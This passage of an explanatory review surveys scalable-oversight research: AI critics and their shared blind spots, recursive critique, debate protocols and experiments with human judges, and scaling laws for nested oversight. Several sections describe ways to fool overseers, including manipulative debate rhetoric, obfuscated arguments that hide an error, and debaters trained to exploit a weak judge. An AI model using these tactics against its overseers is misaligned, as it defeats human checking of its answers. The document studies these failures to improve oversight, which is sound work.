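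A vote can also give more weight to people who are more likely to be right. For raters whose mistakes are independent, the best weight is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the rater's chance of being right. Suppose one rater is 90% sure an answer is wrong and two are each 60% sure it is correct. The first has a weight of 2.2 and the others have 0.4 each, so the group should reject the answer although most of its members would accept it. But if the first rater is right only 55% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure, their weight should be 0.2 and the majority should win.

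AISI lists confidence weighting among its open questions. Researchers could give less weight to a person's less confident ratings, or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Jain and colleagues asked raters how confident they were but did not analyse the answers, so their data might allow an early test. There is some reason for pessimism, because in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw LLM explanations missed far more errors than people who did not, but were about as confident.

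Another of AISI's open questions is whether people judge AI outputs better if they discuss them before rating them. In a discussion, one person can point out a fault that the others missed. But one person's mistake can also spread to the rest, and then five matching verdicts may be little better evidence than one. Having each person privately record a verdict before the discussion would preserve the independent judgements and show whether the discussion improved them.

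Raters who read the same AI critique may give more similar ratings. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored their ratings, though four ratings of one paper can't establish this. If raters are going to vote, it may be better to show them different critiques.

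### When the critic has the same blind spots

The main objection to AI critics is that a critic may miss the same errors as the model it checks. If so, the critic helps much less than its hit rate suggests, like a second human checker who shares the first one's blind spots.

Different language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even after adjusting for accuracy. The paper warns that mistakes could become more alike just as people find them harder to see and defer more to AI oversight.

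Using a critic from another company may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, when choosing the better of two answers, LLM judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. It proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of AI judge. The possible causes it gives are shared training, unclear grading rules, and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

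A critic based on the same model can still help if it catches errors that the person would miss, even if it shares some of the blind spots of the model it is checking. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, a model's critiques helped people find more faults in summaries, some of which the same model had written. Larger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault. However, models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and the gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly narrow in larger models.

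Giving the critic new information may help more than changing the model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) notes that general-purpose AI judges are typically given the user's request and the answer, but not necessarily the developer's instructions or policy. A judge that isn't given a rule can't reliably detect when an answer breaks it. The paper also cites earlier findings that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback. Running the code or finding a trustworthy source can provide that feedback, whereas the same model may only repeat its mistake if asked to think again.

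OpenAI's code reviewer and code-writing agent use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether the reviewer becomes less effective on the agent's code than on human code. They consider it similarly effective so far, although it recovered fewer known bugs in the agent's code when they limited its compute. The known bugs came from an earlier AI reviewer's comments that people had confirmed, so this test doesn't cover errors that both the AI reviewer and the people missed. Planting errors written by someone other than the model would help fill this gap.

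Shared blind spots would do more harm if developers trained models on ratings that people gave with a critic's help, because training would then favour errors that both the critic and the person miss. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce new biases into the ratings. They didn't train a code-writing model on assisted ratings, so their study can't show whether such a model would make fewer undetected errors.

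### Checking the critic

A critique can be as hard to judge as the original work, for instance when it makes an obscure claim about a programming library. One proposal is to have another model criticise the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions directly, some compared two earlier answers, and some also read two critiques of those answers before choosing.

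On school mathematics, individual accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%, but each later stage also used the work of several earlier people. When the researchers equalized the amount of work by letting people at the earlier stages vote, accuracy was 82%, 87% and 91%. Across five kinds of question, critiques of critiques beat a vote among ordinary critiques by 0 to 4 percentage points, or at most about three questions out of 64.

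The researchers then had people judge answers and critiques by two Qwen models, on questions that most of the participants found too hard. On the mathematics questions with the larger model, the results were:

| What people worked from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 44% |
| Two AI answers | 69% |
| The answers and two critiques | 70% |
| All of these and two critiques of the critiques | 66% |

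The larger model alone got 63% right, so people who read its answers did slightly better than it did. Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers, and adding the critiques helped them get one more question right out of 64. A further level of critique also slightly lowered accuracy with the smaller model, on both mathematics and English.

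## Debate between models before a human judge

An AI critic can be wrong, and the person it helps may not notice. Debate adds a second model that is rewarded for exposing the critic's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided.

### Narrowing a question to one checkable point

In the basic game, two models see a question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave more true, useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, and the developer trains both to win. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate or a judge.

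One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers in a huge range, and a small version shows how it works. Alice claims that there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are really 25. She has to divide her count between two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the half he picked:

| Alice's disputed claim | How she divides it | What Bob disputes |
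|---|---|---|
| 26 primes from 1 to 100 | 16 up to 50, 10 above | 1–50 |
| 16 from 1 to 50 | 9 up to 25, 7 above | 26–50 |
| 7 from 26 to 50 | 3 up to 37, 4 above | 38–50 |
| 4 from 38 to 50 | 2 up to 44, 2 above | 45–50 |
| 2 from 45 to 50 | 1 up to 47, 1 above | 48–50 |
| 1 from 48 to 50 | 1 up to 49, 0 above | 48–49 |
| 1 from 48 to 49 | 48 isn't prime, 49 is | 49 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 49 is 7 × 7, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but Bob would have challenged her count there instead. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 splits.

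Debates in ordinary language are less tidy. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that express passport service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument, so the judge doesn't have to weigh Bali's beaches against Alaska's summers. But a judge who stopped listening after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

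If both debaters played perfectly, a judge who can do only quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. By checking a single model's solution, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models and judges are far from perfect.

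The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that testing the claim requires experiments on how people judge arguments. They suggested that researchers could start before models were good debaters by having people act as both debaters and judges.

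### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and the judge questions the expert. The researchers make the expert defend the wrong answer half the time. This imitates the worst outcome of RLHF, a model that argues persuasively for its answer whether or not it is right.

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The team added counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). People wrote all the arguments, and judges had up to five minutes with the text for each judgement.

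Later teams hid the text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters read a science-fiction story and could quote short extracts from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and the quotes. The debaters were either people, many from a university debating team, or GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with stronger AI debaters.

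Two more recent experiments chose judges partly for their existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life, and made sure that about half of the judges began with a false general belief.

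| Experiment | Judges | What they couldn't see | Comparison | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 freelancers selected for accuracy | Nothing, but reading time was short | The text and quotes without arguments | 75% without arguments, 72–73% with them |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Drawn from a pool of 19 students and researchers | The story, apart from quotes | Consultancy | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
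| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | The same pool | The story, apart from quotes | Consultancy | 78% with debate, 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Trained annotators, selected from 30 | The story, apart from quotes | Consultancy, or only the question and answers | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy, 60% with neither |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs | The scientific articles behind the claims | Consultancy | Higher with debate |
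| Carro and colleagues | Online participants without expertise | Nothing hidden, but they lacked the knowledge | Their own earlier verdict, and consultancy | 41% before a debate and 58% after it, 51% before consultancy and 49% after it |

In the first row, judges declined to answer 7–8% of the time. All the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Debate between humans also made checking less work in the study by Michael's team. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, compared with four for consultancies, and revealed only about 3.5% of the story. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Requiring a second round would easily fix this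 last problem.

Debate had no such advantage with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges gave the right answer 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time. Consultancy therefore looked better with GPT-4 than it would with a model that can argue convincingly for either side.

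Khan's team found something similar when they made models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the best. With LLMs as judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. A more persuasive consultant arguing for a wrong answer convinces the judge more often, while in a debate the opponent arguing for the right answer also becomes more persuasive.

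### Hidden text and missing skill

Hiding the text from judges makes debate look effective because it gives the debaters useful information to pass on. Judges who haven't read the story learn facts from every quote, and software confirms that the quotes are genuine. Parrish's judges already had the text and some of the best extracts, so the arguments added little except persuasion.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael's team gave for getting a different result from Parrish's. In Michael's debates, the judge could ask questions, decided when to end the debate, and knew much less than the debaters. The experiments don't separate the effects of these differences. Khan's judges did well in debates fixed at three rounds, which suggests that open-ended length isn't essential.

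In debate experiments with hidden stories, the judge lacks text that the debaters can read, so one quotation may be enough to settle for any reader whether a character was lying. A judge who lacks the debaters' skill may be unable to tell whether a step in a proof is valid, even with the whole proof on the screen. The most capable future models will probably differ from their judges in skill, and the hidden-story experiments provide little evidence about debate under those conditions.

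The study by Carro's team comes closer, because its judges lacked knowledge and no quotation tool supplied it. Judging from the published percentages, 324 people in three groups read a debate about the question they had to answer, and their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. That improvement is real but small for people who had just read a frontier model defending the right answer. The debate group's final accuracy was only 9 points above the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily be chance with 80 to 92 people in each group.

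Judges' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether they were right. In the debate and human-discussion groups, judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could therefore discard the verdicts of unsure judges, but it would pay for many debates it doesn't use.

Results are worse when a weaker AI model judges the debate instead of a person. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro's team also cites earlier work in which, when no information was hidden, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. This weakness matters even for plans that begin with a human judge. People can't judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts.

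Consultancy is also a fairly weak baseline. An ordinary assistant isn't wrong half of the time, as a consultant is, and a judge who accepts the assistant's answers will be right as often as it is. In Khan's experiment, an LLM judge that could read the story was right about 92% of the time, so accepting its answers would apparently have been more accurate than judging debates, which gave the right answer 88% of the time. Debate is worthwhile when people can't assume that a capable model is answering honestly.

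### Errors that nobody can locate

In the example with the primes, Bob has to know the correct count for each half of the range. For a very long range, that could take more computing than any real model has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory assumed an honest debater who could simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, and can win even against an opponent that uses exponentially more steps.

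Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. If Alice says that there is no factor in the first half of the possible range and none in the second, Bob knows that one statement is false but not which one. After a few dozen such splits, he has almost certainly chosen a range that contains no factor, and the judge will find no error there. In this case Bob could show the judge his test instead, but many false conclusions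 have no such short refutation.

Changing the judge's instructions doesn't solve this. If Bob loses whenever he can't point to the error, dishonest debaters will win with long arguments. If the judge distrusts all long arguments, honest debaters can no longer use them, even when a long argument may be the only way to establish the truth.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied with another protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). It goes roughly as follows:

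1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the error. If one step in a 100-step argument is false but all the steps look equally good, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has about a 37% chance of being sound, so the prover hasn't established its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the error is either.

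An honest prover with 100 true steps, each estimated at 99%, gets the same 37%, and correcting one estimate to 100% hardly changes it. The protocol's guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent. It isn't known how many important arguments are stable or have a stable version. A case built from several independent lines of evidence may well be stable, but a long proof in which every step depends on the last isn't. None of the experiments in the table used this protocol, so it is also unknown how well people judge the final claims.

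### Biased judges

Even if the honest debater points out the error, the judge still has to recognise it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can prevent this. In each debate, two LLM debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, one of whom was guilty, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style: more words, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim to anchor the judge's view.

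These styles shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. A judge who would otherwise choose correctly 60% of the time would be right only about 51% of the time when the debater arguing for the wrong answer used one of them. The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked. It may also overstate the usual effect, because it included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six LLM judges.

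People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. This gap may not reflect a bias toward the first speaker, because each of the four stories kept the same speaking order throughout and two of them may just have been harder. Other teams have avoided this problem by having both sides write at the same time or by swapping their order.

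Only one side used the trick in this study. In training, both debaters are usually copies of one model and would both learn whatever works on the judge, so the effects might cancel out. But the study included no debates with two manipulative sides, and such debates might also leave less room for evidence. Carro's team cites one experiment in which debaters trained with a weaker LLM judge learned to exploit the judge, although the training also improved accuracy in mathematics.

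Prior beliefs are another source of bias. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers answered difficult questions on law, surgery and an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their final answers were 73–74% accurate, while accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation.

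This experiment tested checks on a single answer, not debate, and debaters might well have brought up the missing evidence. But the experiment does suggest that judges shouldn't know which answer the model favours. Developers can easily arrange this in training by assigning the sides. It is harder when people are deciding whether a system is safe, because they can guess what the system would say about itself.

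Judges might also do better with instructions about what to look for. In the detective study, people whose written reasons focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. Liu's team suggests checklists that ask the judge to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to each objection. But the people who focused on physical evidence may have been better detectives to begin with, so the checklists still need to be tested.

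### Persuasion with and without the truth

Debate also depends on true claims having some advantage with the audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reasons to doubt that people favor true claims without help. In their experiments, each participant discussed a UK policy with either an AI or a human persuader. AI systems changed attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

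The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

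The study doesn't show that a debater who lies would beat one who tells the truth, because each conversation had only one persuader and the topics were policies on which people can reasonably disagree. In a debate, an opponent can point out false claims that a listener would miss. Debates also usually have strict word limits, such as 150 words per turn in Khan's experiment, which remove much of the advantage of saying more.

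But under a word limit, the honest side may have room to refute only two false claims out of five, because a false claim may take ten words to make and fifty to refute. The original proposal has the judge punish any exposed lie as heavily as possible, so that refuting one is enough. Michael's team dropped that rule because honest debaters also make mistakes, and 8% of the wrong verdicts in their debates involved an honest debater who had said something false. The rule should work better with debaters who rarely make mistakes.

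*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how well LLMs persuade people about questions with right answers when no opponent argues back. When people were unsure, LLMs persuaded them equally well of truths and falsehoods. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident in the truth, so the truth had an advantage mainly where people needed the least help. Khan's team found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, but in that test the judge was an LLM and the debaters could prove their quotations were genuine. Much of the truth's advantage may therefore come from evidence that the judge can verify.

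### Predicting success from the skill gap

Developers would like to know how far a model can outgrow its overseer before oversight fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between two players with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In its usual form, the chance that the overseer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

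where O is the overseer's rating at this kind of contest and S is the rating of the system it oversees. Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A player's rating at oversight can differ from its general ability. In the model, this rating stays flat while the player is too weak to do the task at all, then rises linearly with general ability until more ability no longer helps. Some contests favour the overseer, so a large gap in general ability may become a small gap in oversight ratings.

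The paper also studies nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more of them to get wrong. Imagine a contest whose rules are worth 400 points to the overseer, and a total gap of 400 points. If each step succeeds or fails independently, the formula gives:

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
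|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Engels's team estimated how often nested oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in real contests between AI models. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four were lower when the system under oversight was stronger.

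Debate did much better than the other games, but a judge choosing at random between two debaters would side with the honest one half of the time. If 51.7% is compared with that baseline, the judge's verdict contains almost no information about who is right. Such a verdict would be a very poor basis for trusting a powerful model and a weak signal for training one.

These figures are also a poor forecast for human judges. The contests rated AI models, and nobody knows where a person would fall on the same scale or whether people are near a plateau. A person's ability also stays roughly the same while models improve, so the gap grows with each generation unless the person gets better tools. Ratings also describe average results against existing opponents, but a model trained against particular judges may find weaknesses that those opponents never exploited. Researchers could measure the trend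 directly by having comparable groups of people judge debates by successive generations of models, using questions that have known answers but that the judges can't solve themselves, and checking whether accuracy falls.
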